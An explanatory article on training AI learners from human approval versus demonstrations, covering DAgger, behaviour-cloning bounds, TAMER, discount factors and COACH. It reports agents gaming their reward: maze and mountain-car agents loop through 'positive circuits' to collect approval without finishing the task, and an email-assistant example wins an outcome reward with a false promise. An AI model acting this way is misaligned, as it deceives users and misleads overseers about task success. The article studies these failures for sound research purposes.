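# Training AI systems from human approval rather than demonstrations

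## Demonstrations, rewards and approval: what a person gives the learner

A person can teach a machine learning system by giving it demonstrations, which are examples of the wanted behaviour, or approval, which is a verdict on how good one of the system's actions is. Methods that train a system to copy demonstrations are called imitation learning. Chatbot developers use both demonstrations and approval, and both were used earlier in robotics and game playing. The two approaches require different things of the person and fail in different ways.

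An assistant that answers a company's email might receive a message from a customer whose parcel arrived broken. An experienced employee can give a demonstration by writing the reply herself, so that the assistant learns to write what she would have written. She can instead give approval by reading the assistant's draft and rating it, for example 7 out of 10. The company can also send the draft without anyone reading it, then record six weeks later whether the customer has ordered again. That record is an outcome reward, a score for what happened afterwards. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that lead to high scores, usually uses outcome rewards.

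The employee's own reply gives the assistant one good answer but doesn't show how bad the alternatives are. Her rating scores one draft without supplying a better one. The outcome reward comes late and combines the effect of the reply with the effects of everything else that happened, such as a discount in week three. Her rating is available immediately but can still account for later consequences, because she can mark a draft down if she expects it to annoy the customer next month. This matters a good deal for short-sighted learners.

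### The terms, in words and in symbols

The state $s$ is the situation in which the system has to act: here, the customer's message and the thread before it. The action $a$ is what the system does, here the reply. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that links the two, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r_t$ is the score at step $t$. The return adds up present and future rewards, usually counting later ones for less:

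$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as the same reward received immediately. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

The value of a state is the expected return from that state when the system follows its policy, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. The value of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return when the system first takes action $a$ in that state and then follows its policy. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average.

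An example with invented numbers shows how these are related. Suppose the assistant can respond to the broken parcel with a refund form or a warm apology, and customers score every message they get. The form scores 2, and the next message scores 6, after the money has arrived. The apology scores 5, and the next message scores 0, after the customer notices that nothing has happened. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the form's return is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, compared with 5 for the apology. If the current policy picks each half the time, the state has a value of 6.2 and the form has an advantage of +1.2.

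With $\gamma = 0$ the order flips. The form scores 2 and the apology 5, so a learner trained on customers' reactions will send apologies. The same short-sighted learner will send the form if it is trained on the employee's ratings instead. She knows how such threads end, so she might rate the form 8 and the apology 4.

### Three objectives

| Training method | What the person supplies | What the system maximises |
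|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The demonstrator's action $a^*$ in each state | $\sum_i \log \pi(a^*_i \mid s_i)$ |
| Reinforcement learning from outcomes | Rewards for what happens | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$ |
| Myopic training on approval | A rating $h$ of each action | $\hat H(s,a)$, the predicted rating, for the present action only ($\gamma = 0$) |

Imitation learning trains a policy to give higher probability to the demonstrator's actions. It maximises the logarithm of that probability, which turns a product over a long series of actions into a sum over steps and heavily penalises the policy for giving almost no probability to an action the demonstrator took. The objective doesn't measure the quality of the actions, so if the employee habitually forgets the order number, a perfect imitator will omit it too.

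Reinforcement learning from outcomes is a harder problem because an action affects both its own reward and the states that follow. The value of a reply therefore depends on the replies the system will send later, which change during training. The system must also work out which of its many actions led to the final score.

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes this difficulty. The value of an action then reduces to the rating that the person can be expected to give it now, with no term for later states or for the policy's later behaviour. Training needs only a collection of states, actions and ratings, and a model that predicts the ratings, for instance by minimising the squared error $\sum_i (\hat H(s_i,a_i) - h_i)^2$. This is supervised learning, the same kind of task as predicting house prices from floor plans. To act, the system compares the available actions and takes the one with the highest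 prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that at $\gamma = 0$ the model of the person's reward, $\hat H$, is already an action-value function. Their TAMER framework, which learns from a trainer's feedback, works this way. An email assistant cannot compare every possible reply, so in practice it would generate a few dozen drafts and send the one with the highest predicted rating, or train its policy towards replies with high predicted ratings. Both methods depend on the accuracy of $\hat H$, and choosing the action with the highest prediction tends to favour actions that the model overrates.

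Imitation and reinforcement learning are more alike than the table suggests. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) write both as weighted copying, in which training raises the log-probability of an action in proportion to a weight. In imitation, the actions come from the teacher and every weight is 1. In standard reinforcement learning, the actions come from the system itself and the weight is the advantage, which can be negative. A demonstrator therefore never has to give feedback on the learner's own actions, which causes problems for imitation.

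### How copying errors compound

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy to states and actions collected once from an expert. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that all variants of behaviour cloning are limited because the training data cover the states the demonstrator passed through, but not the unfamiliar ones that the policy's own errors lead to. If an assistant trained on an employee's demonstrations promises a customer something odd in the third message of a thread, it is now in a conversation the employee would never have had. Her demonstrations don't show how to continue it, so the assistant becomes more likely to make another error.

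Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the expert's own states, over a task of $T$ steps, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. The chance that the policy goes astray at some point is at most $\varepsilon T$, and going astray can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the extra loss is at most $\varepsilon T^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this bound is 100, which allows every step to go wrong. A bound that grows linearly, $\varepsilon T$, would be 1.

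Few real tasks make the effects of a slip that severe, but the quadratic growth can occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence, using each output as the input for the next prediction. A slip makes the later outputs wrong until another slip happens to correct them. With the same numbers, the formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes.

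The learner can achieve the linear bound if its error rate is low in the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. $u$ is small if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if recovery is impossible, as when a kart drives off a cliff. The bound is then quadratic again.

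Their method for getting such a policy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The expert first performs the task, and the system fits a policy to that data. Then the policy runs, mistakes included, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action she would take there. The system adds these labeled states to the old data, fits a new policy to all of it, and repeats the cycle.

The effect was clear in two video games. In a kart race on a track that floats in space, behaviour cloning did not improve with more demonstrations, because good laps are much alike and none shows how to recover from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of training data per round, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player therefore often got stuck against obstacles, while the player trained with DAgger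 encountered this situation in training and learned to get past them.

DAgger is still widely used. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard remedy for compounding errors, and its central idea is now applied to language models as on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student model on text the student has produced. Li and colleagues used DAgger to train two small models to repair software over many steps, with a larger model as the teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the two models solved 27.3% and 29.8%, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative training method in the comparison. However, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, warn that even a capable teacher can mislead after the student has gone wrong. For example, an employee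 who writes excellent replies may not know how to rescue a thread in which the assistant has promised a free television.

DAgger is still imitation learning because the expert supplies actions rather than judgments. But as in training from approval, the person responds to what the learner did.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For years the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap closes under conditions that are common in practice. The old bound takes the error rate per step as given. They asked instead how many complete demonstrations a learner needs if it maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, as language models do. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the policy falls short of the expert, with probability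 at least $1-\delta$, by no more than

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. The length of the task does not appear in the bound, so with a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 0.014 whether the task takes ten steps or a thousand.

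The proof measures error per run, whereas the older argument measured it per step. Until their first disagreement, learner and expert pass through the same states, so the share of runs that contain a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. If that share is 1%, the learner loses at most 1% of $R$. An error rate of 1% per step is much worse, because if the errors are independent, about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one. The two results are therefore compatible. A policy that errs once in a hundred steps can still do badly, but fitting it to enough complete demonstrations reduces the share of runs that contain an error, however long the runs are.

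The result depends on three conditions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. It must use the same parameters at every step, as a neural network normally does, instead of learning a separate rule for each. The total reward must also not grow with the length of the task. If every step adds its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with length, and it can grow quadratically if the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues also show that, under the first two conditions, no method of querying the expert beats behaviour cloning in every case.

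Their experiments mostly support this. For a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall hardly changed with length across runs of 50 to 500 steps. It did grow with length in a bracket-matching task, which they attribute to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the sequences get longer.

The first condition may not hold when the expert is human. The employee may remember a phone call that the assistant doesn't know about, and then no policy available to the assistant matches hers. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied a version of this problem in simulated walking robots, where the expert saw the full physical state and the learner saw only observations. As they added random noise to the motors, copying did worse relative to reinforcement learning.

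Imitation is even harder when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a joint. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps small disturbances by itself. Text consists of discrete symbols, so this result does not apply to it.

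Learning from fixed demonstrations can take far more data when the expert makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and a learner that must match what the expert would do without these slips. The number of demonstrations required grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, a 1% slip rate multiplies the requirement by less than 3, and a 20% rate by about five billion. If the learner can query the same unreliable expert in the states the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially.

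In a test on adding 31 numbers with a 20% error rate per symbol, behaviour cloning learned nothing, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, even after a million queries. A variant that Sriraman and colleagues derived from their theory reached perfect accuracy. Success therefore depends on how the learner uses the expert's answers, not only on querying the expert.

Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem that shows clearly how an expert's judgements can convey more than her demonstrations. In the states that the learner reaches, the expert reports how much worse each possible action would be than her own. A learner with these scores needs only a handful of attempts. A learner that copies her actions has to reproduce all her habits, including those that make no difference to the result, so the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the complexity of her behaviour.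 Foster and colleagues call such constructions "somewhat contrived", and the scores help only when they concern the learner's own attempts.

### What each signal asks of the person

A demonstrator has to be able to do the task in a way that the learner can copy. This is fairly easy for writing email, but may be impossible for finding a proof that nobody has found or controlling a robot with six legs. The demonstrator's skill also limits what the learner can achieve through behaviour cloning, because the objective is to match the demonstrator, with no reward for surpassing her.

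A person giving approval judges an action rather than demonstrating it. A manager who writes clumsy emails may still recognise a gracious one. Knox and Stone add that the interface can be the same for every task, that the trainer watches the learned behaviour as it develops, and, more speculatively, that rating takes less expertise and mental effort than demonstrating. With $\gamma = 0$, however, the judge has to consider an action's later consequences, which reinforcement learning would otherwise leave to the algorithm. If she gives the warm apology a 9 because it reads well, no later reward will correct that rating.

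To give an outcome reward, a person only needs to recognise a good result. She does not need to be able to write the reply or have an opinion about the draft, as long as she can tell whether the customer came back. However, the reward provides little information. Li and colleagues note that a software agent's whole attempt, made up of many steps, typically yields a single score. The score also leaves out how the result came about, so if the assistant kept the customer by promising a repair that the company does not offer, the record in week six still shows a success.

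## TAMER: training by button presses, and how far ahead to look

In the 2000s several research groups tried to train software the way people train animals. Two used clicker training, which relies on positive signals alone, to teach tricks to a robotic dog and a simulated one. Another group let the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, reward and punish a program called Cobot. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen. Cobot and the kitchen agent used a standard reinforcement learning method, with a person's approval as the reward to be added up over time.

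W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, then both at the University of Texas at Austin, thought this was a mistake. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they argued that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before responding to it. Her signal already reflects those effects, so the agent doesn't need to add later signals to it. They built this idea into TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which sets the discount factor γ to 0.

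### From a key press to an action

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to reward it (+1) and another to punish it (−1). She can press rapidly to send a stronger signal. At each time step the program reads $h$, the signal received since the previous step. If $h$ is zero, the program changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped pressing out of satisfaction.

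The program then has to work out which action she meant. In Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second, this is easy. In mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to get out of a valley, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. People need at least 200 milliseconds to react, so the car has always moved on by the time the trainer presses the key. TAMER therefore spreads each press over several recent actions. It assumes a probability density $f$ for the trainer's delay, and gives each action a share of the credit equal to the probability that she was responding to it:

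$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here action $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step's action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Next comes the model of the trainer. TAMER describes each action in its situation by a list of numbers, or features, $\phi(s,a)$, and predicts her reward as a weighted sum of them, $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. When a signal arrives, the program blends the features of the recent actions according to their credit, $\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i \phi_i$, and corrects the weights by a step of size $\alpha$:

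$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot \bar\phi)\,\bar\phi$$

If the model predicted 0.3 and the trainer pressed the reward key once, the error is 0.7. The correction raises the prediction for these actions and similar ones. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward in its new situation, and the cycle repeats. The predictions can be too high or too low as long as they rank the actions as the trainer would.

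Reinforcement learning programs usually try some actions at random to find out what they lead to. Knox and Stone found that TAMER didn't need this random exploration in their tasks. When the trainer punishes an action often enough, its predicted reward falls below another action's, and the agent tries that one instead. The method fails if there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about.

The credit rule applies feedback only to past actions, but people also react to what they think is about to happen. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the example of an adult who shouts when a child walks towards a dangerous street, before the child has done anything harmful. The paper describes a version of TAMER that also accepts feedback on intended actions, so that a robot can learn to avoid a disaster without first causing one.

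### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained mountain car agents. At least a quarter of each group could not program, and Knox and Stone did not tell any of the trainers how the agents learned.

The Tetris trainers practised twice, and the results come from their third attempt. By the third game, their agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines per game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could make the agent any better. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learn from the game's score:

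| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER became competent far faster than the other methods, but the best of them eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Knox and Stone had expected such a limit, since the agent learns only from the trainer.

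In mountain car, the engine is too weak to climb straight out, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. The measure is the number of time steps it takes to reach the top. Each person trained three agents for 20 attempts each, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One version was tuned to do well over the first three attempts and the other over all 20. The TAMER agents were faster on average than the first version throughout. They beat the second version for the first five attempts, then roughly matched it. The TAMER agents took the fewest total steps over all 20 attempts.

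Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. Agents whose trainers had no background in computer science, four of the 19, did as well as the rest or marginally better.

A person could have demonstrated either task by playing it, but the experiments include no learner trained from demonstrations. Knox and Stone argue against demonstrations for tasks that a person can judge but not perform, such as flying a simulated helicopter. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* later reported the first use of TAMER on a physical robot, Nexi, which learned to navigate around a person.

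### Deep TAMER

The first TAMER agents depended on features that a programmer had chosen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network so the agent could learn from the screen image. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

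Two recent frames of the game contain 51,200 numbers, and a person cannot press a key often enough to train a large network on that much input. Warnell and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, before any person was involved, they trained one part of the network to compress the frames into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. This required only frames from a game played at random. The trainer's feedback was then needed only to train a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units. Second, they stored every feedback signal and reused it. A trainer gave feedback about once every 25 time steps, but the program updated the network immediately after each new signal and also every ten steps from stored ones.

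Nine people played two games themselves, practised training for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine ended with an agent that bowled better than they did. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two leading deep reinforcement learning methods, Double DQN and A3C, also failed, even with 50 to 100 million steps of training.

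Most of the agents exceeded the trainers' own scores, which would have been the target in imitation learning. This fits the claim that people can recognise better play than they can produce, though two games are too few to measure anyone's skill reliably. Warnell and colleagues did not vary the discount factor, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from $\gamma = 0$.

### How earlier projects had discounted approval

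Knox and Stone had taken up that question some years before. Researchers rarely set γ below 0.9 when rewards come from a programmed scoring rule. For *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone looked up the values used in earlier projects where people gave the rewards, writing to colleagues for three unpublished values. Every project had discounted human reward unusually steeply, though nobody had remarked on it. Cobot used 0.7, the virtual kitchen used 0.75, and three other projects used 0.75, 0.9 and 0.9. A project on training an artificial limb used 0.99, but its time steps were five milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only 13% of its value.

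They suspected that the reason was people's generosity. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone went back to the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris and mountain car. Of these, 45 had given more reward than punishment, and one had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game had given mostly positive feedback.

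### Positive circuits

Generosity causes trouble when an agent adds up future rewards and the task ends at the goal. Suppose a robot stands three steps from a goal. Its trainer gives +1 for each step forward and a mild −0.2 for each step back, and the episode ends when the robot arrives. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking straight there is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 \approx 3.$$

The robot can also step forward, step back, and carry on like this indefinitely. Each round trip earns 0.8, and the whole sequence is worth

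$$\frac{1 - 0.2 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 40.$$

A robot that maximises its return will therefore never finish. It will keep repeating what Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, a loop that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. At $\gamma = 1$ the circuit's value is infinite, so no finite reward at the goal can outweigh it. When $\gamma$ is below 1, a circuit that earns $\bar r$ per step on average is worth roughly $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$.

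The choice is starkest one step from the goal. The last step earns 1 and ends the episode, while turning back and then looping earns $(\gamma - 0.2)/(1-\gamma^2)$:

| γ | Value of taking the last step | Value of turning back and looping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 39.7 |

At $\gamma = 0$ the robot compares +1 for a step forward with −0.2 for a step back, and walks to the goal. With these invented rewards, it starts to avoid the goal once $\gamma$ passes about 0.70. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the trainer could prevent this by pressing the reward key 40 times for the last step, or by punishing every step back as heavily as she rewards a step forward. Knox and Stone thought it might be severely unnatural for people to give reward without creating any positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn more reward than punishment.

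### The maze with an ending

The full study, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015, has six experiments. In the first, Knox and Stone reused the records of the 19 mountain car trainers. They fitted a model of each person's rewards, fixed it, and had an agent learn from it for 4,000 attempts at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Performance was best at low values and collapsed near 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of the 19 models produced the worst possible result, in which the car failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 did. The agents had still learned to collect approval, since for all 19 models the car collected more predicted approval per attempt at $\gamma = 1$ than at 0. All five of the agents that Knox and Stone watched at $\gamma = 1$ were going round in circuits.

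But these people had trained agents with $\gamma = 0$, and might have rewarded a far-sighted agent differently. The second experiment therefore used live training. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, taught a simulated frog robot called Kermitbot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves, at about 0.8 seconds per move. Each participant first steered the robot to the water three times with the arrow keys, then practised training it, and finally trained it for the experiment until it had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Knox and Stone told participants to teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible, promised the better-performing half 25% more pay, and let them decide what to reward.

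Knox and Stone assigned people at random to a robot with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After they had removed incomplete and careless sessions, 42 people remained, between seven and ten per group. The robot used a new algorithm, VI-TAMER, which keeps TAMER's model of the trainer but replaces the choice of the most pleasing next action with planning. It knows the layout of the maze, and about 40 times per move it recalculates the value of every cell from the latest reward model:

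$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the cell to which action $a$ leads. In so small a maze this keeps the robot close to the best possible behaviour for its objective. If it fails to reach the water, the objective is at fault, and poor planning can be ruled out.

Success fell steadily as γ rose. Significantly more robots reached the water all five times at $\gamma = 0$ than at $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006) or $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03). The difference between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$ was not significant, and each group had too few people to distinguish small values of γ from one another.

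In every group, the trainers whose robots never reached the water gave more reward relative to punishment than all the other trainers. The higher $\gamma$ was, the more punishment trainers had to give for the robot to succeed. All ten trainers of the fully short-sighted robot gave more reward than punishment, while most of those at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 1$ did the opposite. One participant at $\gamma = 0.9$ reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

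Because the maze has a finite number of cells, Knox and Stone could check each person's reward model for positive circuits directly. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3%), though the article's preview of its results gives 86.6%. Even among the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback, half had created one. These circuits do no harm to a robot with $\gamma = 0$, which is why many of the same people were successful trainers.

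### The maze without an ending

An agent that expects a lot of future approval loses all of it when the episode ends, so reaching the goal acts as a penalty. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task continuing. When the robot reached the water, it returned to the start and could keep earning rewards. Little changed for the participants, but the robot's estimate of the value of reaching the water now included the rewards that would follow.

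In the three-step example, the robot that keeps walking to the goal now earns +1 on every step forever, which is worth 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 40 for stepping back and forth. If a generous trainer adds a constant $c$ to every reward in a continuing task, the value of every policy rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and their order stays the same. In an episodic task, which ends at the goal, the constant adds more to policies that take longer.

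Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, with 107 people after exclusions, and first reported the results in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. The effect of γ largely disappeared. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 moves, the highest rate of any group, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, though the gap between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.057). Generous trainers no longer did worse. Knox and Stone say this was the first time anyone had consistently trained a far-sighted agent with live human reward.

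Equal performance by short-sighted and far-sighted robots would seem to give little reason to prefer the harder method, so Knox and Stone tested what the successful robots had learned besides the route. They first placed each robot in ten cells away from the shortest path. Robots trained with a higher γ found the water more often, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached it from all ten cells. Some robots may have passed through these cells more than others during training, so the difference may not be due to γ alone.

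The experimenters then blocked the route two cells before the water, forcing the robot to find another way round. Nine of the 19 robots trained at $\gamma = 0.99$ reached the water within 100 moves, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. A robot with $\gamma = 0$ has learned only which move its trainer liked in each cell, which doesn't help when that move is blocked. The robots trained at $\gamma = 0.99$ could combine the layout of the maze with the high reward near the water to plan a path that their trainers had never shown or rewarded. But a trainer who simply rewards every correct move and punishes every wrong one gives the robot no information about the goal, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

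Demonstrations were available here too, since every participant had already steered the robot to the water three times. A system that copied those runs could probably have learned the route without any key presses of approval. But it would have had trouble when the path was blocked, as the short-sighted robots did, and it would have had little information about what to do in cells the participant had not visited.

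### When the agent cannot plan perfectly

VI-TAMER updates every cell of the maze many times per move, which is feasible with 30 cells but not in a task with billions of states. Practical algorithms concentrate on situations near the agent's current one. In the fourth experiment, Knox and Stone gave the robot a planner that simulated paths of 40 moves from its current position, again with $\gamma = 0.99$. In the continuing maze, these robots took an average of 272 moves to first find the water, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER.

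Knox and Stone suspect that the trainer's generosity is again the cause. Every cell starts with a value of zero. A few key presses that give reward raise the values of the cells around the robot, while distant cells, including those near the water, stay at zero. The robot keeps returning to places where it has been rewarded, and the trainer cannot reward moves near the water because the robot never makes them. Starting unknown cells at high values would encourage exploration, but the robot would then ignore its trainer's feedback for a long time.

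The fifth experiment reused the 19 mountain car models but made that task continuing too. This improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99. Performance still declined above γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The best value, 0.7, beat full short-sightedness (γ = 0) by only eight steps, which could be chance.

The last experiment closed a loophole by adding a pit closer to the start than the water was. In the original episodic maze, a trainer could succeed with a far-sighted robot by punishing everything, because the robot would hurry to the water to make the punishment stop. With the pit nearby, the robot could end the punishment sooner by falling in. VI-TAMER in the continuing maze again did best. In the episodic version, the robot with the weaker planner succeeded more often than the one with the stronger planner (p = 0.04). Knox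 and Stone write that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it," and the weaker planner probably helped here because it was worse at finding the positive circuits.

They concluded that an agent trained by human reward should either be short-sighted or treat its task as continuing. They recommended short-sightedness for applications at the time because of the problems with local planning. They expected far-sighted learning to bring the greatest gains eventually, but left it to future research.

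### The price of short-sightedness

With $\gamma = 0$, the trainer has to convey how to act in each situation, because the reward model can't represent the purpose of the task. Knox and Stone write that this forces her to "micromanage the agent's behavior". In the maze, she has to approve of every turn, including those that temporarily lead away from the water, and start again if someone moves a wall. A far-sighted agent could in principle work from a single reward at the goal and find a better route than the trainer knows.

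The trainer also has to look ahead herself. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) describes an experiment in a simulated grid of 100 cells, where a program replaced the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly when the feedback was plain reward for what had just happened, because it contained no information about which moves would lead to reward later. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that takes future rewards into account, coped with all three kinds. So did a version of COACH, which treats feedback as a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour.

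People seem to give the kind of feedback that TAMER needs, at least in small tasks. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people trained virtual animals, responding to isolated actions in one experiment and to an animal that learned over time in another. In both, their feedback was more consistent with commenting on actions than with giving rewards for the learner to maximise. This would also explain positive circuits, because someone who says "good" each time a dog steps in the right direction does not expect the dog to step back in order to hear it again.

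Knox and Stone could only speculate that giving reward is easier for the trainer than demonstrating the task, because none of the six experiments measured effort or included a group that taught by demonstration. In the maze, making 19 moves with the arrow keys may well have been less work than judging a robot's every step for several minutes.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), by Knox, Stone and several colleagues, points out that the methods used to fine-tune ChatGPT and similar language models also in effect set the discount factor γ to 0. These methods learn a reward function as if for a task with many steps, then apply it to each response as a separate choice. TAMER used short-sightedness to make human approval usable, and the MONA experiments later adopted it as a safety measure.

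## COACH: feedback as a judgement relative to current behaviour

TAMER treats a key press as a score for an action in a situation, regardless of what the learner usually does there. But teachers sometimes judge an action against the learner's usual behaviour. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for getting through a piece slowly and wince at the same performance a year later. If people train machines this way, a reward means something like "better than what you usually do", and a program that stores it as a fixed score will learn the wrong thing.

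In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people give feedback relative to the learner's current behaviour. They then designed a learning algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), to fit what they found.

### The same step, praised and punished

Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They were told beforehand that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and +50, with labels for a mild electric shock, scolding, praise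 and treats, and a midpoint that meant doing nothing.

The dog followed a script and learned nothing. On its first two walks it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group. On the third walk every dog made the detour. All participants therefore judged the same first step from the same square, and only the dog's history differed:

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean response to the first step of the third | Median |
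|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the detour in a dog that used to trample the green, and to punish it in the other two dogs. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Fatigue could explain that decline, but it can't easily explain a switch from reward to punishment.

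This result comes from one step in one scripted task, and it doesn't perfectly fit the theory MacGlashan and colleagues propose. A trainer who compares an action only with the learner's current habits should be indifferent when a dog that always takes the detour takes it again. Participants punished that dog, so they were probably also comparing its action with the best route.

### Three training strategies and the advantage function

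MacGlashan and colleagues describe three feedback strategies that depend on what the learner currently does. With diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it. With differential feedback, she responds more strongly to large improvements or declines than to small ones. With policy shaping, she rewards a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then punishes it once the learner can do better.

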